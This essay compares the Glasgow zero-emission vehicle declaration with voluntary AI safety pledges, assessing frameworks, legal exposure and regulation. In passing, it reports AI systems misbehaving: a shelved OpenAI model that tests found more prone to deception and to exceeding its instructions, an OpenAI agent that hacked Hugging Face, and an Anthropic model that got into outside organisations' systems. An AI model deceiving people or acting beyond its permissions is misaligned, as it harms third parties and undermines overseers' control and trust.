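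Game theory predicts this reasoning from a producer that restrains itself while its competitors do not. It is also an admission that the earlier promise was not binding. One reviewer for the institute argued that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The policy director of METR, a research organisation that had helped Anthropic develop its first framework, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

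Some revisions expanded the frameworks. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue the wrong goals, and risks from models used inside the company. Meta described its dangers in more detail, and Anthropic committed to external reviews. The companies promised to examine more risks but promised less about what they would do if those risks became too great. SaferAI's researchers had already found commitments that companies had weakened without clear justification, and complained that companies often published no record of what had changed or why.

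All four companies are still on the Seoul list. They have behaved much like Ford and General Motors, which loosened their targets but remained signatories of the Glasgow Declaration. A clear breach is equally hard to prove, because no company has announced reaching the point at which the Seoul promise would require it to stop.

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on several well-funded companies, including some in China, stopping at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify. These conditions resemble a minimum-participation clause, but nobody has specified how many companies must join, what would trigger the pause or who would decide.

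### Safeguards added and tests left out

Less drastic commitments have held up better. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold in its framework, so it added the stronger protections the framework prescribed. In an international review of AI safety research, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.

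In 2026, Meta similarly placed Muse Spark in the "high risk" category for chemical and biological dangers after testing it, then released the model with added protections that, by its own assessment, reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity, one step below its top category.

These are the best examples of frameworks apparently guiding decisions. Each company had written down what it would do if a test came out badly, and it acted when a test came out badly or was inconclusive. The filters and tighter security the companies added cost money, and filters sometimes block harmless requests. But they ran the tests themselves, judged the results and decided when the protections were good enough. They might also have added the same protections without a shared pledge, particularly since Anthropic's framework is older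 than the Seoul commitments.

The record on testing has gaps even among the leaders:

- OpenAI disclosed that it completed external testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. The Seoul text asks for risk assessments before deployment, but whether internal use counts as deployment is open to argument.
- Google DeepMind modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round of safety tests, although it described the changes.
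- Meta left out tests for manipulation.
- xAI published no tests of whether its Grok 4.1 model could speed up AI research, and its report on the model assigned no level of risk.

None of the nine developers ran a controlled trial of how much its rated flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none obtained a fully independent review of its tests. Companies often pay the outside testers who examine their models, and the Future of Life Institute counts this as a limit on the testers' independence. The same problem could affect the auditors that companies must hire under the 2026 White House accord.

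### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A company that holds back a finished product gives up sales, so a delayed release is stronger evidence of restraint than a framework. Several large releases in 2026 were delayed or restricted, but in some cases the US government had asked for or ordered the restrictions. OpenAI limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, then released the model to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). These two cases are therefore not evidence that voluntary pledges work.

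On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model, which could handle more complex tasks with less human help, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*).

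Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for the decision and linked it to the company's recent pauses in developing other models over similar concerns. But Jackson argued that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

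The decision had a downside, though it may have been temporary. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

Little suggests that a pledge required the decision. Jain referred to the company's own standards, and Jackson called the move "seemingly unilateral". The thresholds in OpenAI's framework, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A tendency to deceive users falls outside these categories, so the framework probably did not oblige OpenAI to stop.

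Anthropic's earlier caution with its Mythos model may be a similar case. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic judged it too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. Yet the Future of Life Institute lists no decision under Anthropic's framework about the cyber risks of Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the same period, apparently because the framework had no formal threshold for such risks. If so, two of the clearest cases of restraint in 2026 involved dangers for which the companies had not promised to hold a model back.

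A pledge could still have helped indirectly. OpenAI promised the White House in 2023 that it would test models before release, and a company that tests regularly is more likely to find a reason to stop. OpenAI's president signed the newest pledge, a White House accord, the day after the company confirmed it was holding the model back, so the accord may also have influenced the decision. The accord calls for companies to monitor whether their models behave as intended, and launching a deceptive model weeks later would have been embarrassing. But OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. Customers do not want an agent that deceives them or ignores their limits, and any harm it caused could have led to lawsuits or new rules.

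OpenAI has not published minutes of the release decision. They would help separate these explanations, particularly if they showed that staff had cited a public commitment to argue against a commercial case for launching. Comparing OpenAI with companies that did not sign is no easier, because DeepSeek or Alibaba could have shelved a model for the same reasons without announcing it.

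## Effects of pledges on reputation, legal exposure and regulation

If OpenAI's public promises influenced its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, it was probably because the company feared embarrassment or lawsuits. A pledge could affect these risks in three ways. Signing might protect a company from blame, refusing to sign might attract blame, and breaking a promise might do more harm to a company than never having made it. Any of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

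### Blame for the carmakers that stayed out

In Glasgow, Helen Clarkson of the Climate Group placed everyone who was "not at the table" on the "wrong side of history", but she named nobody. Michigan Public's *COP26 sees pledges to transition to electric vehicles* named carmakers that had stayed out, including Toyota and Volkswagen. Carmakers with about four fifths of world sales were outside the declaration, which probably made the blame easier for each of them to bear.

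Toyota attracted more criticism than most, some of it from investors. In 2023 three European funds (AkademikerPension, Storebrand and APG) asked its shareholders to demand a yearly review of the company's climate lobbying. About 15% of the votes supported the proposal. The funds objected to Toyota's lobbying, not to its refusal to sign the Glasgow Declaration, so the vote is weak evidence that refusing harmed the company.

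Press coverage of Toyota then improved. As growth in electric car sales slowed in some Western markets in 2023 and 2024, business reporters began to describe the company's preference for hybrids as foresight. In January 2024 its market value passed the previous record for a Japanese company. Toyota's reputation seems to have depended on whether its forecast of demand looked right, and hardly at all on the declaration.

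### What share prices show about climate promises

Investors' views are easier to measure than the public's. Researchers estimate how much a company's share price would have changed on a given day, based on the wider market, and subtract that from the actual change. The difference, called the abnormal return, is a rough measure of how investors reacted to that day's news about the company.

*Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives and shareholder wealth* (Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn, 2011) applied this method to companies that joined Climate Leaders, a US government programme whose members set targets for cutting greenhouse gases. These companies' shares fell significantly when they announced they were joining. Companies that joined Ceres, a network with more general environmental commitments, had no significant abnormal return.

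The fall suggests that investors believed the promises, since shareholders lose nothing from a promise they don't expect a company to keep. It also suggests that they expected the cuts to cost more than any gain in reputation was worth. The same test would not reveal much about the Glasgow Declaration. General Motors, Volvo and Mercedes-Benz had announced their electric plans months earlier, so investors learned little from their signatures.

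*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracked 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Of these, 88 missed their targets and another 320 stopped mentioning them. The companies that missed their targets saw no significant change in share price, media coverage, environmental ratings or pressure from shareholders, even though announcing the targets had improved their coverage and ratings.

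This finding is the best evidence against the idea that breaking a pledge harms a company more than never making one. A company could be rewarded for announcing a target and not penalized for missing it. The main doubt is whether the finding applies to shared pledges, since these companies had set their own targets and few outsiders were watching the deadline. A public list of signatories should make failure easier to notice. The carmakers' retreats were noticed, but reporters mostly covered them as business decisions.

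No comparable share-price evidence exists for AI pledges. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when they signed the White House accord, and a safety pledge is only one small influence among many on Google's or Meta's share price. Anthropic's case suggests that investors tolerate a retreat from a safety pledge. Seven months after the company dropped its commitment to pause development, its leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to a Reuters report cited by Basu.

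### Carmakers in court

In September 2021 the German environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe filed climate lawsuits against Mercedes-Benz, which signed the Glasgow Declaration in November, and BMW, which did not sign. Greenpeace backed a climate case against Volkswagen that November, and Volkswagen did not sign either.

The plaintiffs relied on a ruling earlier that year by Germany's constitutional court that delaying emissions cuts could unfairly restrict people's freedom later. They argued that a carmaker violated their rights by using up too much of the remaining carbon budget, and asked the courts to make the companies stop selling combustion cars by about 2030. Mercedes-Benz already had a similar conditional goal, but Deutsche Umwelthilfe wanted a binding commitment, so neither that goal nor the company's later signing of the Glasgow Declaration ended the case.

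Regional courts dismissed all three suits in 2022 and 2023, and higher courts rejected the appeals against Mercedes-Benz and BMW in late 2023. The judges broadly held that companies obeying existing law had done nothing wrong and that stricter limits were a matter for parliament. The suits began before or around the time of the declaration, so signing it did not attract them, and it did not provide a defence.

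A voluntary pledge can also create legal risk. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government was planning. Within weeks the Justice Department was investigating whether the four had broken antitrust law by coordinating. It closed the investigation in February 2020 without taking action.

In the costliest case, Volkswagen admitted rigging emissions tests, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued it in 2016 for advertising its diesel cars as clean. Buyers eventually received more than $9.5 billion. Volkswagen had told customers something untrue about a product they bought, so the FTC didn't have to show that the company had broken a treaty or missed a target.

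### When an AI promise becomes enforceable

The FTC sued Volkswagen under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The agency treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The same test applies to claims the company was free not to make. In 2012 Facebook, now Meta, accepted an FTC order over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

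Deception law could also apply to an AI developer. Suppose a company tells business customers that outside experts test every model before release, then skips the test to meet a launch date. The FTC could argue that customers relied on the claim. It would struggle to do so if the company had written only that it "may consider" outside testing, since that is hardly ever false. A company is also much safer openly dropping a promise than quietly breaking it. The law therefore makes precise promises more valuable to the public but riskier for the company, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

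The FTC would also have to choose to bring the case. President Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI after the White House accord. Duball pointed out that he left out the FTC. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws, so signatories could still be sued if the FTC does not act.

State legislatures have gone further by making frontier safety frameworks directly enforceable. The table compares their laws with the FTC Act and the EU's AI Act.

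| Law | What officials can enforce | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | Truth of public claims that matter to customers | Usually an order first, then fines for violating it |
| California's frontier AI act, in force since January 2026 | The framework a large developer publishes, and its statements about following it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, plus reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
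| EU AI Act, enforceable against these developers since August 2026 | Legal duties that apply whether or not a company signed the Code of Practice | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked bad publicity. Under California's law, the state's attorney general can now sue it. The law covers every large frontier developer, so one that declined every pledge would still have to write a framework and follow it.

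But the law holds a company only to its current framework, and the company can weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, and gave its reasons publicly. A $1 million fine is also tiny for companies of this size, although a court's finding that a developer had lied about safety could hurt it more.

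Private lawsuits so far rest mainly on harm and only secondarily on promises. OpenAI had signed every major safety pledge on offer but still faces a class action over an incident in which one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Duball, the plaintiffs allege a violation of California's computer-fraud law and cite the frontier AI act to argue that the agent's autonomy does not excuse the company. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida has separately asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

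### Signatories and Meta under the EU's rules

Signing is more likely to protect a company in Europe than anywhere else. The European Commission told developers in 2025 that signatories of the Code of Practice could expect a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, while companies that did not sign might receive more requests for information. The AI Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

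The grace period ended on 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be roughly $6 billion.

Three weeks later, on 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the "simple request" was less simple than its title suggests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions to leading developers covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies.

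In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the Code in full, as the companies that had received information requests from the AI Office. The requests followed the Hugging Face hack and an incident in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the AI Office wrote to the companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

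Signing therefore did not spare OpenAI and Anthropic the first known inquiries. It may still help them later, since these were only requests for information and the Commission could treat their signatures as a reason for leniency when considering any fines. The episode also does not show that signatories get worse treatment, because the AI Office was responding to hacks and Meta may have been among the recipients that Virkkunen did not name.

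Meta's refusal has had no visible legal cost so far. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no AI Act case against it. Meta does have other problems in Brussels, which are easy to mistake for punishment:

- On 3 December the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The case falls under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, with fines of up to 6% of turnover. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) dates the start of these proceedings to April 2024, fifteen months before Meta refused the Code.
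- The Commission has also ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' earlier terms of access to WhatsApp for up to three years while an investigation continues. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, Meta had first banned the assistants and then charged them fees. The dispute is about competition, not safety.

Outsiders would not see some of the drawbacks of staying out of the Code. Proving compliance without it must take Meta's lawyers and engineers some time, and the Commission may examine the company more closely in future. Meta's political standing in Washington did not suffer. Fourteen months after Joel Kaplan criticised the Code, his chief executive signed an accord at the White House that he had largely drafted.

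### A lawsuit over promises to slow down

In September 2026, AI companies faced the same risk that the four carmakers ran in 2019. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to improve AI models more slowly, and committed his company to giving outside evaluators access from within. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day to match that commitment. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay but announced no similar commitments.

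Lau and colleagues report that four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini quickly filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The subscribers sued companies whose leaders had only expressed support as well as those that had made promises.

The suit may fail, and it did not deter OpenAI, which paused training of its most capable models within a week of the first reports of the case. Still, antitrust law treats types of pledge differently. An agreement to hire auditors barely affects what customers can buy. An agreement among rivals to develop more slowly looks more like a cartel, even if safety is the motive. The promises that would restrain companies most may therefore carry the greatest legal risk, unless a government authorises them. American banks had already found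 that membership of a climate alliance could become a liability.

### How a pledge could forestall a law

Companies might accept these risks if a pledge kept a stricter law away. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that people have to spend time and money learning about a problem, organising and lobbying to win a new law, so companies can discourage them by fixing part of the problem first. Lyon and Maxwell developed this argument in later work.

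Suppose a law would be worth 10 units to the public and a campaign to win it would cost 4. The public would campaign and gain a net 6. If the companies first volunteer restraint worth 7, a law could add only 3, less than the campaign would cost, so the public would not campaign. The public then gets 7 instead of 6, and the companies avoid the further restraint the law would have required.

In this example, forestalling the law leaves both sides better off only if the companies keep their word. If they deliver only 2 of the promised 7 and the public finds out too late to act, it gets 2 instead of the 6 it could have had. This danger is greatest when outsiders cannot check the promises, as with most AI pledges.

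The argument also implies that companies do little when a law is unlikely. If people expect a campaign to succeed only three times in ten, its expected value is 3, less than its cost of 4, so they won't campaign and companies have no law to forestall. Maxwell and colleagues found support for this in American data on toxic chemicals. Factories cut their releases more in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, their measure of the threat of regulation. Residents of those states may also have pressed companies as customers or neighbours, which could also explain the cuts.

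In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) used experiments to measure how learning about an industry's voluntary programme changed demand for environmental regulation among voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect on activists and officials is striking, since they should be harder to placate than the average voter.

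The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. A pledge therefore protects signatories less from regulation when some companies abstain, which gives signatories a selfish reason to want their rivals to sign. Toyota and Volkswagen stayed out of the Glasgow Declaration, and this gave campaigners an obvious argument that voluntary action was not enough.

People may be easier to placate when they overestimate what a voluntary measure achieves. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments in which support for the tax fell when participants could also choose a mild measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. Telling people how little the mild measure would achieve, and presenting the tax as less costly, removed the effect. Such experiments measure what people say they want, not whether a bill passes.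 If pledges work the same way, honest reporting of their results would do much to stop them from displacing laws.

### How a pledge could prepare for one

Defenders of pledges argue that pledges often lead to laws. A pledge gives lawmakers tested wording and evidence that companies can meet its terms. It can also split an industry, because a company that already bears the cost of restraint has reason to want its competitors bound by the same rule.

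Frontier safety frameworks fit this account well. California made them compulsory for large developers in a law signed in September 2025, sixteen months after the Seoul commitments. Several companies had already published frameworks, so lawmakers had little need to invent a new kind of document. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

The pledge may have made California's AI law possible while also limiting what it required. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and made it easier to hold developers liable for catastrophes. A year later he signed one that mostly required companies to do what the leading ones were already doing. The evidence that the pledge weakened the law is only circumstantial, because Newsom's stated objection to the first bill was that it singled out the largest models, not that voluntary promises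 had made it unnecessary.

Britain and the EU had already set out their main laws on zero-emission cars before anyone signed the Glasgow declaration. The declaration did not stop the EU from adopting its 2035 standard, but it did little to bring the standard about either. The declaration's low coverage may help explain why it did no harm, if Malhotra and colleagues are right that partial pledges placate people less.

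### The Senate on the day of the accord

On 29 September 2026, a bill to require AI safety reviews failed in the Senate a few hours before the White House published its accord with six AI companies (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

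Cruz said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for independent judges. He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. The reasons Roll Call reported do not include the accord.

The bill's prospects were already poor. Gold (2026) described trouble on 11 September in the separate negotiations that seemed most likely to produce a law, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Reuters (2026) reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* that the draft under discussion there included a "duty of care" that would have let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the government block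 unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

By the middle of the month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the November elections as "essentially shut". Early on the 29th, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and his Democratic negotiating partner, Amy Klobuchar, had confirmed their talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the elections.

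This timing makes it very unlikely that the accord killed Warner's bill. Disputes over state law and who should hold the new powers had stalled legislation weeks earlier. The theory that companies make pledges to forestall laws also fits poorly, since they should offer least when a law looks least likely, although what they offered was indeed light. They may have been thinking beyond September, about the elections and state legislatures.

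The accord did give opponents of regulation something to cite. After the White House lunch, House Speaker Mike Johnson declined to commit to any legislation and praised the industry's "statement of principles" for its internal and external reviews. Malhotra and colleagues' results would predict roughly this response from an official. But Johnson had not been pressing for a strict law beforehand, so the accord may have given him an argument for a position he already held.

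Other senators were not satisfied. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for very large stock market listings would restrain themselves. Josh Hawley, a Republican, called the same day for mandatory testing of models before release. Warner promised to keep pushing his bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

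The accord had left open the possibility of a law, and two months later demand for one had grown. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal proposals on 4 December. All three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in force. The toughest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. It was also the only one with a Republican sponsor. Congress had passed none of them, and most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

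The accord probably deserves little credit for these bills. Two of the three rely on independent organisations to check models, much as the accord relies on outside auditors. But California had already passed laws to certify AI evaluators and register AI auditors, which Newsom signed on 9 September, almost three weeks before the lunch at the White House. The companies' repeated hacking incidents, which continued through September, are a simpler explanation for why politicians wanted more than a promise.

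## Whether evidence from cars applies to AI safety

Using the Glasgow Declaration as a precedent for AI involves an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. The declaration, which the largest producers declined to sign, had little visible effect on what its signatories did.
2. AI safety pledges resemble the declaration in the ways that determine whether a pledge works.
3. AI safety pledges that large developers or governments decline will therefore probably have little effect either.

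Sales figures and company histories support the first premise, although they cannot rule out a modest effect. The second premise is more doubtful. The car record is useful evidence of whether companies keep costly promises when nobody penalises them for backing out. It is weaker evidence of how much a pledge can reduce harm when important producers do not sign, because the harms from cars and AI can accumulate differently.

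### Adding up emissions and adding up risks

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whichever car emits it. If signatories with 25% of emissions cut theirs by 40%, the total falls by 10%. That reduction could shrink if some emissions shift to non-signatories, but non-signatories that emit as much as before do not cancel it.

The most important question about catastrophic AI accidents is whether anyone causes one. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but as an illustration, suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is then 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If four of them sign a pledge and cut their own risk to 0.1%, the total drops to 1.4%. The total would be much higher if the fifth developer were less careful than the others.

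| Abstainer's yearly risk | Total before the pledge | Total after four signatories cut their risk from 1% to 0.1% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 1.4% | 72% |
| 5% | 8.7% | 5.4% | 38% |

In the second row, the signatories have almost eliminated their own risk, and the abstainer accounts for nearly all of the remaining 5.4%.

However, the abstainer dominates only because it is riskier. Small independent risks nearly add up, as emissions do. In the second row, the signatories start with 4 of the 9 percentage points of risk, or 44%, and cut their own risk by 90%. Simple addition gives a total reduction of 40%, close to the actual 38%.

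AI pledges differ from car pledges mainly in how their coverage can be measured. A carmaker's share of sales is a fair guide to its share of emissions, but an AI developer with few customers could account for most of the risk if it tests its models poorly. Market share could therefore greatly overstate how much of the risk an AI pledge covers. If the careless developers are the ones that stay out, AI pledges are less likely to work than the Glasgow Declaration.

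The best reply is that the careless developers might sign. If only the developer with the 5% risk signed and cut it to 0.1%, the total would fall from 8.7% to 4.0%, a larger drop than if the other four all signed and it did not.

### When the least careful developer sets the level

Some AI dangers combine differently from emissions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes shared goods by how individual contributions combine. In the standard case, which includes emissions cuts, the total is the sum of what everyone provides. In the weakest-link case, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian) gives the example of a city wall that protects the inhabitants only as well as its lowest point.

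Protection against deliberate misuse of AI can depend on the developer with the weakest safeguards. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon can try several models and use the one that refuses least. If five models are equally capable, filters on four of them achieve little if the fifth has none. A critique of OpenAI's safety framework, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), similarly argues that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other developers could still release dangerous ones.

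The speed of development may work in the same way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, the danger depends on how far the more capable firm has moved ahead of safety research. If safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development, two years of racing put AI ahead of safety research by one year's progress at top speed, whether one firm races or both do. One firm's pause therefore doesn't reduce the danger while the other keeps racing.

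For dangers like these, AI pledges are less likely to work than the Glasgow Declaration. A car pledge can still deliver a quarter of the benefit if it covers only a quarter of emissions. An AI pledge may deliver no benefit even if it covers four out of five developers.

The best counter-argument comes from Hirshleifer's own analysis. In the weakest-link case, the smallest contribution sets the total, so a member that contributes less cannot rely on the others to make up the difference. Suppose a safeguard costs each of five developers 2 and is worth 3 to each of them, but only if all five adopt it. Once four have adopted it, the fifth gains 3 − 2 = 1 by joining. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the least free-riding in weakest-link games.

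Having no safeguards is also stable in this example, because a developer that acted alone would lose 2 and gain nothing. A pledge could help by giving each developer a reason to expect the others to act. Varian notes that a legal standard of care can similarly steer people towards the best of several stable outcomes. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI is harder to coordinate than past arms control was, but it also cites Katzke and Futerman's view that a race to superintelligence is mainly a problem of trust. On their view, developers would hold back if they were confident that their rivals would too.

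But this works only if every developer values the safeguard enough. Varian shows that the member with the lowest benefit relative to its cost sets the level, and that the others will at most match it. If one developer values the safeguard at only 1, it won't pay 2 for it, and the other four then have no reason to pay either. Frameworks that let a company relax its requirements when competitors relax theirs fit this pattern.

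Developers probably do value safeguards too little. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that a developer that slows down for safety falls behind its competitors, while society gets the benefit. Hirshleifer's argument is therefore strongest for disasters that would ruin the developers themselves, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and much weaker for harms that fall mostly on other people.

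### Cheaper batteries and published safety methods

Signatories can also make it easier for those who haven't signed to follow. The Glasgow signatories said they would "increase economies of scale" to make the transition cheaper and easier for everyone, according to the UK government's text. Hoppe and Scheewel consider faster technological change the declaration's main near-term benefit, ahead of the emissions it saves directly.

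*Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020) estimated that the price of lithium-ion cells fell by 20% each time the cumulative size of the market doubled between 1992 and 2016. Earlier estimates ranged from 14% to 30%. At 20%, three doublings cut the price roughly in half. In 2025 the average battery pack cost $108 per kilowatt-hour of capacity (BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour*, 2025), 93% less than in 2010 (ESS News' *BNEF*).

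The declaration's share of this fall is probably small. If it had raised cumulative battery production by 10%, a learning rate of 20% would imply prices about 3% lower than otherwise. Toyota and Volkswagen would benefit from the lower prices as much as Ford. Even the 3% estimate assumes that production causes the whole price fall. Ziegler told MIT that research and development accounted for most of the cost reduction over about two decades, including the years after batteries went on sale. BloombergNEF attributes the latest fall to excess factory capacity, fierce competition and a cheaper battery chemistry.

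China, which did not sign the declaration, has the cheapest batteries. Grover's *Stationary Storage Leads Price Drop as Li-Ion Packs Fall 8%* gives an average price of $84 per kilowatt-hour there, with prices 44% higher in North America and 56% higher in Europe. Signatory countries may therefore have gained more from China's factories than China gained from their pledge, although the Chinese company BYD did sign.

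Published research may be an equivalent for AI safety. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety knowledge tends to spread because AI researchers have usually published openly, and gives the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Copying a published method costs almost nothing and doesn't require building a factory.

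Even if a test for dangerous biological knowledge is free to obtain, running it takes staff time and computing power, may delay a release, and gives most customers nothing they would notice. A reluctant developer therefore has much less commercial reason to run it than a reluctant carmaker has to sell electric cars once batteries are cheap. This too makes AI pledges less likely to work than the Glasgow Declaration.

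The main exception is safety research that also improves the product. Safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. It made chatbots more useful, and developers around the world adopted it. Pledges that fund such work could change what non-signatories do. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety methods are often entangled with methods that make models more capable. Companies and governments then have a reason to keep the safety methods secret, and signatories may be especially reluctant to share the ones that non-signatories most want to copy.

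### Counting cars and measuring safety

Anyone with sales data can count electric cars. People disagree about whether to include plug-in hybrids, but once they settle that, they get the same number. AI safety has no agreed unit of measurement. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes responsible development as including a willingness to abandon unsafe projects and delay unsafe releases. Outsiders can observe some delays, but they cannot count the models a company would have held back if a test had gone badly.

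Catastrophes are too rare to show how safe an AI developer is. A developer with a 1% yearly risk of causing one has a 90% chance of avoiding it for ten years, and a developer with a 0.1% risk has a 99% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to distinguish the two. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested judging AI as people judge airlines, by punctuality and time since the last crash (Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so even a low accident rate becomes visible. Reese's idea could work for common AI failures, such as models entering systems without permission, but not for the disasters that safety pledges mainly aim to prevent.

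The AI industry has only just begun to discuss a shared measure. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development in November 2026, with perplexity as the measure. Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

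A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and for developers to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

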